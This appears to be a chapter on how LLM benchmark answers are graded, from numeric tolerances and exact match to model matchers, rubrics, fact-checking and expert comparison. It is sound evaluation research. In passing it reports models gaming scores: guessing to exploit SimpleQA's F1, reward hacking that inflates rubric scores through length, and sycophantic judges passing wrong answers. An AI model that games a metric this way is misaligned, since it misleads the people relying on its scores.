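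Haas and colleagues accept a response that contains less than the gold answer if it still gives what the question asked for. When asked for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, "San Francisco" is enough, although the gold answer adds "California". For the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters marry, they accept either the episode number or the title. Chandak and colleagues instead require the response to cover everything in the gold answer, which would make "San Francisco" wrong if the matcher applied the rule literally. With instructions like theirs, it is safer to keep gold answers to only what the question asks for.

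A list of accepted names and synonyms usually has gaps that show up only when models start answering. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading lessons, reports that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from its list. Adding such a synonym later is consistent with setting the grading rules in advance, as long as a person confirms that it is correct and the team regrades every model.

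### How close a number has to be

OpenAI's original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. Under that rule, 8,333 was wrong for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, because the gold answer is 8,282. Haas and colleagues instead accept any number within a range, whose width depends mainly on the size of the number.

| Kind of answer | Margin | Share of numerical answers |
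|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Most measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Most larger quantities | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | Not applicable | 8% |

The accepted range for the UN answer is now 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 counts as correct. This seems fair, since either number would be good enough for a reader who wanted the figure.

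The 5% margin is harder to defend for some questions, such as one that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The gold answer is 2,111,578, but anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 passes, so an answer of "2.1 million" gets full credit. The question should drop the word "exact", or the accepted range should be narrower.

A percentage is also the wrong measure for some quantities. A 1% margin on the longitude of Lilongwe would be a third of a degree, or about 36 kilometres, while for a city close to the Greenwich meridian it would be a few metres. Haas and colleagues evidently noticed this, because they set a far narrower range for Lilongwe. For a 105-kilometre cycle race, they allowed two kilometres either way, which is nearly 2%. The table therefore works best as a starting point, with a person setting the range for each question.

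Chandak and colleagues use a single rule for all numbers. If r is the response and g the gold answer, they accept r when

|r − g| / ((r + g)/2) < 0.01,

that is, when the difference is less than 1% of the average of the two. This is simple and works well for most physics and chemistry problems, but it breaks down at the edges. If the gold answer is the year 2004, any year from 1985 to 2024 satisfies the formula. If it is zero, as in the nitrogen problem, then a response of exactly zero gives 0/0, which is undefined. A sensible matcher will probably ignore the formula in both cases, but a program would apply it.

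Graders also need a rule for words such as "around". For a gold answer of 120,000 with a range of 118,000 to 122,000, Haas and colleagues' instructions class "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. If the grader accepts "around 120k" as correct, which seems natural, a model that puts "around" before every number gets credit when it is right and no penalty when it is wrong. Judging the number and ignoring "around" would prevent this.

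### How the SimpleQA score treats guessing

With three possible grades, a single percentage no longer describes the results. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified therefore use the F1 mentioned earlier, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. If there are N questions, of which the model attempts A and gets C right, it simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers. A model that attempts 10 of 100 questions and gets all of them right has an accuracy of 10% on all the questions and 100% on those it attempted. Its score is 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%. So a model can't do well by answering only the few questions it is sure of.

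But very different models can get the same score, as two results from 2025 show. The first five rows of the table come from Haas and colleagues' figures.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Incorrect | 16.3% | 69.1% |
| Not attempted | 64.5% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 54.1% | 28.7% |
| SimpleQA score | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 96% |
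| Correct minus incorrect | +3 | −41 |

Claude and Gemini received equal scores, although Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and Gemini 96.9%. Gemini got somewhat more questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude would be much safer for someone who acts on the answers without checking them, though someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Gemini.

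It also rewards guessing. Suppose that a model attempts one more question and has a probability p of getting it right. The expected score becomes 2(C + p) / (N + A + 1), which is higher than before whenever

p > F/2.

A model that scores 28% can expect to raise its score by guessing if the guess has more than a 14% chance of being right. If Claude had guessed on all the questions it declined and got 15% of them right, its score would have risen only from 28.3% to 28.9%, and it would have given 55 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The threshold rises with the score, up to 50%, so the weakest models have the most reason to guess.

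AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and a hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Applying this measure to SimpleQA Verified clearly separates the two models, with rates of 20% and 96%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

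The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, though. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%. The simplest remedy is to publish the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

### Comparing the words

Exact match is the oldest and cheapest way to apply the rules. A program usually removes capital letters, punctuation and articles from both texts, then checks whether they are identical. Word overlap gives partial credit. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the response.

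Neither method accounts for what the words mean. One gold answer in SimpleQA Verified is "University of Massachusetts Amherst". The response "UMass Amherst" is right, but it shares only one word with the gold answer and gets an overlap score of 0.33. "University of Massachusetts Boston" is a different university, but it gets 0.75 because it shares three words with the gold answer.

Kamalloo and colleagues reported in 2023 that both methods miss many correct answers from language models, and Bulian and colleagues had already trained a small model in 2022 to recognise equivalent answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge 141 answers that two language models had given to questions from three older benchmarks. People accepted 115 answers and rejected 26. Exact match missed 48 of the 115 and accepted none of the 26, which would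 have lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 48%.

A looser rule, which accepts any response containing the gold answer, missed only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. It would mark "It wasn't Athens" correct when the gold answer is "Athens".

Feng and colleagues then compared several graders on answers from older question-answering systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows average credit instead of counts.

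| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Word overlap | 7% | 67% |
| Gold answer appears in the response | 6% | 28% |
| Bulian and colleagues' model | 40% | 15% |
| Language model that sees the gold answers | 3% | 20% |

Exact match did even worse here, probably because chatbots answer in whole sentences. Bulian and colleagues' model errs the other way and accepts far too many wrong answers.

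The errors matter more because they depend heavily on a model's style and so don't affect all models equally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on questions from 15 benchmarks and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the gold one. For questions about a given passage, it used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that accounts for word order. The 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families scored 12 to 31 points lower than when a language model judged their answers. People checked a sample of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. The Gemma models followed the format almost perfectly and still lost up to 31 points, often because they wrote a long answer where the gold answer was a few words.

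Wrong grades can also spoil decisions that depend on them. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to adjust two models' stated confidence, as a company might before showing users only the answers above a confidence threshold. Exact match had marked many correct answers wrong, so the adjusted confidence was too low. At a threshold of 80%, the adjusted models withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the experiment with new questions, the overall loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

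Exact match is still useful as a first step because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. A program can accept answers identical to the reference answer and send only the rest to a more capable grader.

### Comparing mathematics

Math-Verify, a widely used tool for grading mathematics, parses the model's answer and the reference answer as formulas and checks whether they are equal, so it can accept 0.5 for 1/2 or x² + x for x(x + 1).

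The program first has to find the formula in the response, and this is often where it fails. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B put more than 60% of its mathematical answers in the wrong format. Its measured accuracy fell by 30 points, 29 of them because of the format, and it dropped 13 places among the 36 models. The program agreed with the language model grader on only 73% of responses on MATH, compared with 94% on the simpler word problems of GSM8K.

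A model's ability to follow format instructions should be scored separately from the correctness of its answers. That ability may well matter to a business that feeds answers into other software, but a developer who reads that Llama ranks low in mathematics will conclude that it can't do the mathematics, even if it lost marks only for formatting.

### With and without the gold answer

A language model can read an answer in any format and recognise a paraphrase, whether it grades without the reference answer (as a judge) or with it (as a matcher). Chandak and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. They measured how well each method agreed with Math-Verify's grades, which they treated as correct.

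| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Taking the option that the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) was a far better grader with the gold answer than DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) was without it. Because Qwen2.5-7B got about half of the problems right, a π of 0.72 means that the judge was wrong about 14 times in 100, and a π of 0.97 means one or two errors in 100. Showing DeepSeek-V3 the gold answer cut its errors to about one in 100.

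Math-Verify's failures in the other study do not appear to undermine these figures, even though its scores were used as the ground truth here. If it had often failed to find Qwen's answers, the matchers' scores would have differed from its own, and they almost never did. The two studies tested different models, and Qwen2.5-7B evidently wrote its answers in a form that the program could parse.

MATH is also where matchers are least necessary, so Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions whose answers are often words. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro by hand, 200 from each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, and 792 responses to GPQA-Diamond, where each model answered all 198 questions. They measured agreement only on the questions that suited the open format, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Even Qwen3-4B, used as a matcher, agreed with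 a human grader almost as well as the other human did. The larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers were within the range of disagreement between the two humans, and all the reference-free judges did worse.

The judges' mistakes were mostly false positives. Chandak and colleagues think that judges often accept a response because it looks right, and suggest a link with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with people. Such errors most inflate the scores of models that write convincingly when they are wrong.

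Some of these false positives may not be mistakes. The human graders relied on the gold answers, so when a gold answer was wrong, the study counted a judge as mistaken for accepting a correct response. Wrong gold answers are common enough in published benchmarks to have made the judges look somewhat worse than they were. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the judge also did poorly on MATH, where a wrong gold answer is easier to detect.

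The choice of matcher seems to matter little, at least among capable models. When Chandak and colleagues ranked models with DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers, none of the differences in rank were statistically significant, and they saw no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers. Older models were much less reliable, and grading with Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, was only about as good as using multiple choice, which helps explain why benchmark makers preferred multiple choice for so long.

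Teams with millions of responses to grade can use an even smaller model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one with 210 million parameters on about a million responses that a larger model had graded. It takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop, and it agreed with the larger model on 94% of MATH responses and 88–91% of responses to questions about a passage. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy because the larger model graded both the training and test responses, so the small model could learn the larger model's grading patterns, including its mistakes. An error rate of around one in ten on the passage questions is also too high for comparing models with similar scores.

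### Does a person have to write the gold answer?

If matchers depend so much on the gold answer, it matters who wrote it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions that finance professionals wrote and answered, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models also graded the responses, with different reference answers or none.

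Without a reference answer, a model was a decent grader only on questions it could answer itself. When GPT-4o graded single responses to questions it had answered correctly, it agreed moderately with the experts (Cohen's κ of 0.46). On questions it had got wrong, κ fell to 0.16. Giving it its own answer as a reference didn't help on those questions (0.13), but giving it the expert's answer raised κ to 0.81. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, graded better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them.

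Krumdick and colleagues tested whether the gain came from human authorship or from correctness by comparing several kinds of reference on the questions that the experts judged GPT-4o to have answered correctly. The table shows agreement with the experts across all five graders.

| Reference answer | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
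| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person but deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The human-written answers did slightly better than the confirmed GPT-4o answers, but the margins of error overlap. Whether an answer was correct mattered much more than who wrote it. A wrong reference was much worse than none, even though it was written in the style of a human answer. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can verify a model's answers instead of writing their own, but that some human checking is unavoidable.

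This supports having people verify answers more than having people write them. It could also make gold answers quicker to produce, since each finance question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. But the comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer. It got 32% of the finance questions wrong, and for those a person would have had to correct the draft or start again. These are also the questions on which a grader needs the reference most. Verifying drafts therefore saves the most time on easy questions, though stronger models will extend the saving to harder ones.

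GPT-4 wrote the published reference answers to the 40 questions from MT-Bench, and nobody checked them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 (37.5%) were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Today's models would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but someone would still have to check the answers to find the wrong ones.

Using a grader's own answer as the reference also made it more lenient toward its own responses than having no reference. It is therefore safer to draft the gold answers with a model that is neither the grader nor under test. The harm from a wrong reference probably carries over to short answers, but the size of the effects may not, because the references in this study included full calculations and a single name or number gives a grader less to compare.

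### When the list of gold answers has gaps

A matcher's accuracy depends on its list of accepted answers. In Feng and colleagues' comparison above, the language model with access to the gold answers gave correct answers 20% less credit than they deserved, largely because the lists omitted those answers or were out of date. Human graders looked up the facts themselves without seeing the lists. They judged about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset to be right, but only about 4% of those marked right to be wrong, so a match is much more trustworthy than a mismatch.

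Feng and colleagues built a grader around this difference. The grader normally accepts a response that matches a gold answer. Otherwise, it checks the response against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, which a language model prepares from the question alone so that the response can't influence the choice of facts. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader uses its own knowledge and gives partial credit when it is unsure.

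The new grader reduced the credit withheld from correct answers from 20% to 8%, but raised the credit given to wrong ones from 3% to 7%. It also cost about four times as much, at $0.0034 per answer. Ordinary matching was more accurate on answers that the dataset had already marked correct. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the underlying model, the new grader no longer had a lower average error than the others.

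The method makes sense for old datasets that nobody is going to repair. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions with verified answers, it would be better to have a person read the responses that don't match the answer list, starting with those that several models share, and add the valid ones. Later models are then graded against the corrected list, and the grader doesn't have to rely on Wikipedia.

### Answers that are easier to check than to compare

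Some questions have too many correct answers to list. "Name a prime number between 100 and 200" has 21, which is manageable, but a question that asks for a prime with 50 digits has far too many. A matcher with one of them as its gold answer would reject nearly every correct response. A short program can test whether the number is prime and has 50 digits without needing a gold answer.

Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a network in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. A program can measure the path quickly, but deciding whether a response has the same structure as a stored network can be much harder. They call this second problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution, though mathematicians haven't proved that it is. The more basic difficulty is that a correct network can differ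 from the stored one, so even a perfect comparison could mark a correct answer wrong.

In these cases people should verify the checking program instead of a gold answer. They can give it responses they know to be right or wrong, including for awkward cases such as a network with no path between the two points. The same approach works for computer code, which a program can run on test cases, and for mathematical proofs written in a language a computer can check. Translations and summaries also have many good versions, but no program can test whether one is good, so graders need a list of criteria.

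## Grading long answers

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have taken ibuprofen for two weeks and now have black stools, and asks what to do. A good reply says that their stomach may be bleeding and that they should stop the ibuprofen and get medical help today. Another good reply might put this in a different order or add a warning sign. If the first reply is the gold answer, a matcher can detect the differences, but the gold answer doesn't show which of them matter. If a reply gets all this right but also recommends a dangerous painkiller, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes it well.

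*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, rejects matching against a single reference answer because several replies may be clinically appropriate. Legal answers pose the same problem. Nagl's review of how they are graded, *SoK* (2026), reports that a measure of word overlap correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores for legal summaries. A language model that compares an answer with an expert's solution does better. But on BenGER, a set of German legal cases, such a grader disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the expert's.

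Evaluators have tried replacing the single gold answer with a rubric, a check of each fact, or a direct comparison of two answers.

### Adding and subtracting points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark that uses rubrics. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that each has its own physician-written rubric. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

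Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model grader reads the response and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the response meets it. The score is

S = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points).

The table applies this formula to a made-up rubric for the ibuprofen question and three made-up replies.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
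|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get medical help today | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the stomach may be bleeding | +7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells the person to stop the ibuprofen | +6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance, such as fainting | +4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions that iron tablets can also blacken stools | +3 | Yes | No | No |
| Recommends a similar drug, such as naproxen | −10 | Yes | No | No |
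| **Score** | | **20/30 = 67%** | **27/30 = 90%** | **16/30 = 53%** |

Reply B rightly ranks first, but A scores higher than C even though A recommends a drug that could make the bleeding worse and C is just two safe sentences. Raising the penalty to 15 points would lower A to 50% and put it last. This would not reliably fix the ranking, because A would score above C again if the rubric had a few more minor points that A met.

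A more reliable fix is an override that sets the whole score to zero if the answer recommends such a drug. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the Artificial Analysis index, an answer that fails any "blocking check" scores zero. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, argue that weighted sums can't easily express overrides, alternatives or criteria that depend on one another, so they write rubrics as short computer programs instead.

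Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A model grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether an override would have helped, and it would have worked only if the grader had noticed the errors.

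### Requiring every criterion

GDP.pdf, the long-document test in the Artificial Analysis index, uses the strictest rule. A response to one of its 100 tasks passes only if it meets every criterion. All three replies to the ibuprofen question would fail under this rule, though B would fail only because it doesn't mention iron tablets.

Sid and Ritvik (2026), in *GDP.pdf and the Retrieval Layer*, count 1,275 criteria in the public set, about 13 per task. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, has published results under both rules, and the table shows five of the models.

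| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8% | 57.03% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 50.98% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2% | 40.03% |

GPT-5.5 leads under the strict rule, but Claude is very slightly ahead on the average. Mistral and Nova tie under the strict rule, although Mistral meets far more criteria. If GPT-5.5's misses had fallen at random, it would have met all 13 criteria on only about 3% of tasks (0.7676¹³). It met them all on 25%, so its misses must be concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 69% of the criteria on average.

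The strict rule suits work in which one omission ruins the result, such as an insurance answer that overlooks an exclusion. It requires every criterion to be essential, and the iron tablets criterion probably isn't. It also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a response that meets all 13 criteria will fail about 23% of the time, whereas its average score would drop by only two points.

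The best scores have since risen to about a third. Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* with 33.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35% on Surge AI's own leaderboard. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

### Physicians against the model grader

OpenAI tested HealthBench's grader by having physicians judge whether responses met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgments, which came from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same response on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

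The physicians' agreement of 77.5% should be compared with the roughly 65% expected by chance, given that they marked 77% of the criteria as met. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. In the study described at the beginning, the two people who graded legal answers with the gold answers in front of them reached 0.88 on a similar measure.

OpenAI's model grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", and a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians' agreement with one another on the same scale ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

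This result doesn't cover the thousands of physician-written criteria that each apply to a single conversation. Agreement on those may well be higher, because it is easier to see whether a reply mentions iron tablets than whether it hedges appropriately. Nagl cites evidence that experts agree almost perfectly on well-defined yes-or-no criteria.

More work goes into each rubric in HealthBench's successor. For *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, all based on conversations that physicians had with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote the conversation and the rubric, another reviewed both independently, and a final round settled any ambiguities. GPT-5.4 grades the responses, and the main comparisons average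 the scores of eight responses to each task.

Specialist physicians also answered every task, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. They scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The benchmark deliberately includes extra tasks that OpenAI's models found difficult, which puts them at a disadvantage. But OpenAI also uses physicians' rubrics to improve ChatGPT, so the model has probably had practice at covering the points in a rubric, unlike a physician who writes a brief note for a colleague.

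A comparison without this scoring formula gave a similar result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians rated replies for accuracy, completeness and other qualities, and preferred the newer GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to those written by physicians. This makes it less likely that the rubrics alone produced the lead, although OpenAI ran this test too.

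### Checking one fact at a time

A grader can also start from the response instead of a list of what it should contain. FActScore, introduced in 2023, had models write short biographies, then split each biography into single statements and checked each statement against Wikipedia. The score was the share of statements Wikipedia supported.

Google's SAFE (2024) has a language model check statements by searching the web instead of Wikipedia. On about 16,000 statements, it agreed with crowd workers 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was wrong about 7% of the time, much less often than the crowd workers.

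A share of true statements ignores what the response leaves out. "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug. Black stools have several causes" would score 100% and could cost the person their life. SAFE's makers therefore combined the share of supported statements with a target number of them. With a target of 20, a response with two true statements and no false ones gets

2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18,

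because it is fully accurate but supplies only a tenth of the target. This punishes evasive replies, but 20 trivial facts still count for more than the one instruction to get help today. Splitting also loses the connections between statements. A biography that merges two people with the same name can consist entirely of statements that are true of one or the other.

Later evidence from law suggests that the method's reliability depends heavily on the material. LeMAJ, one of the systems in Nagl's review, splits legal answers into small points and checks each against the source documents. Its verdicts on correctness correlated with experts' at 0.70 on one set of questions and only 0.26 on another. That was still better than the 0.02 to 0.08 for a grader with general instructions to judge correctness. Splitting the answers also raised agreement among human graders from 0.77 to 0.88.

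Nagl notes that such a method supplies neither weights nor a grade. It works best alongside a rubric, which covers what the answer must contain, while the fact check catches false statements that nobody thought to list.

### Blind comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main measure of professional work, uses expert rankings instead of written criteria. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet or a legal memo. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

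The comparisons were only partly blind. The filenames didn't include model names, but OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same work, agreement is the average of

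1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The experts were 21 points above that level and the automatic grader was 16 points above it. The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which may mean that it favours responses like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

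The experts are expensive, though. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. If each took an hour and graders earned $50 an hour, testing one model would cost $99,000. Ranking several models' work in one sitting would reduce the cost per model.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether comparing answers works better than scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, practising lawyers either scored all three versions with an expert-written rubric or picked the better of each pair. They favoured the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% when using the rubric, with ties counted as half. Comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for the rubric.

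When the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, rankings from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from rubrics had a correlation of 0.150. Pooling makes the difference look larger because a modest majority among many lawyers is enough to produce the right order.

The better versions were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker versions to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. That leaves about 6 of the 17 points, not much more than the rubric's 4. The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer work, because careful legal analysis takes space. It is also uncertain how much the versions differed in quality, since GPT-5.4 preferred the intended better one in only 67–69% of comparisons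 between adjacent levels.

Comparison therefore seems better for ranking models on work whose quality is hard to describe. But it doesn't show what a developer should fix, whereas a rubric gives a reason for every lost point. A model's win rate also depends on what its answers were compared with.

### Longer answers collect more points

Rubrics favour long answers because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. When *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to score well on rubrics, its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that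 required something to be absent.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) defends rubrics by arguing that graders reward coverage rather than length itself. Longer answers to the same question scored higher there too. But one family of models averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, and another averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520, so the graders evidently gave no credit for padding.

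Even when the graders are reliable, the rubric can still be flawed. For example, a model that lists every possible cause of black stools will earn points that a sensible doctor would forgo to get the person to hospital quickly.

HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this lowers Claude Opus 5's score from 67.94 to 57.76. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 59.08 after the deduction, and its answers average about 3,100 characters, which implies a score of roughly 62 before the deduction. The deduction therefore moves GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude. Evaluators should publish both scores, because the right penalty depends on how much the reader wants to read.

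Developers can also tune their systems to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers scored worst when they were under 2,000 characters, because they left out things the rubrics required. Its developers told it to cut filler but never doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses, which is tuning to a test but also good advice for a doctor.

The reliability of a length correction depends on the data used to estimate it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the effect of length by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, then applied that estimate to ten models. It treats the adjusted scores as a check on the main results, which is sensible because asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

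### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A grader following a rubric can reject a good answer because the rubric's author had a different one in mind. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong. Nagl shows how hard it is to write a rubric that complies with this rule.

Suppose a legal question gives four points for deciding whether a contract is valid and six for calculating the damages. A candidate who argues convincingly that the contract is invalid doesn't go on to calculate damages. Scoring the answer out of ten limits it to 40%, while scoring it out of four could give full marks for much less work. The question writer needs a separate set of criteria for this route, with a comparable number of points.

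If the candidate is wrong about the contract and leaves out damages as a result, German law doesn't allow the examiner to penalize the same mistake twice. An examiner scoring from a simple list of criteria would do that automatically.

Rubric writers can avoid some of this by giving credit for reasoning instead of for a particular conclusion. *MedRealMM* used the original doctor's reply only as a starting point for the rubric, and physicians then revised or removed criteria that were too specific to it. No writer will foresee every approach, so the grader also needs a way to flag answers that take an unexpected one and pass them to a person, who can add the approach to the rubric.

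### Criteria written by models

Good rubrics are expensive. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a set of practical legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time, or $150 at $50 an hour. Having a model write the criteria and an expert review them might reduce what this could cost.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Model graders picked the better response 27 percentage points more often with these criteria than with criteria written by models.

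The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed what a person would take for granted. If someone asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, a good answer includes places to rest, although the request doesn't mention them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where generated criteria lacked the fine clinical detail of those written by physicians.

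The 27 points probably overstate the everyday loss, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead graders. Today's best models might also do better than the ones they tested. Another problem is that different models write quite different rubrics for the same task, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics. The result therefore depends partly on which model writes the rubric.

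Skimming a draft rubric is a poor safeguard because the worst fault is usually a missing criterion. A model might propose that the ibuprofen reply should be clear, show concern and recommend a doctor. An expert would accept all three criteria and might not notice that none of them penalises naproxen. As with gold answers, it is safer for the expert to write down the essentials before seeing the draft. The team can then test the rubric on a few answers that experts already know to be good or dangerous. If Reply A gets full marks, for example, the rubric is missing a criterion.

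### Does expert disagreement set a limit?

Experts disagree about some grades because the question is unclear. For part of HealthBench, physicians had separately labelled what made each conversation uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. They split in only 13.4% when the medical evidence was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Two doctors who both know that the evidence is unclear can easily agree that a reply should say so, but if a conversation omits the patient's other medicines, each doctor may make different assumptions about them.

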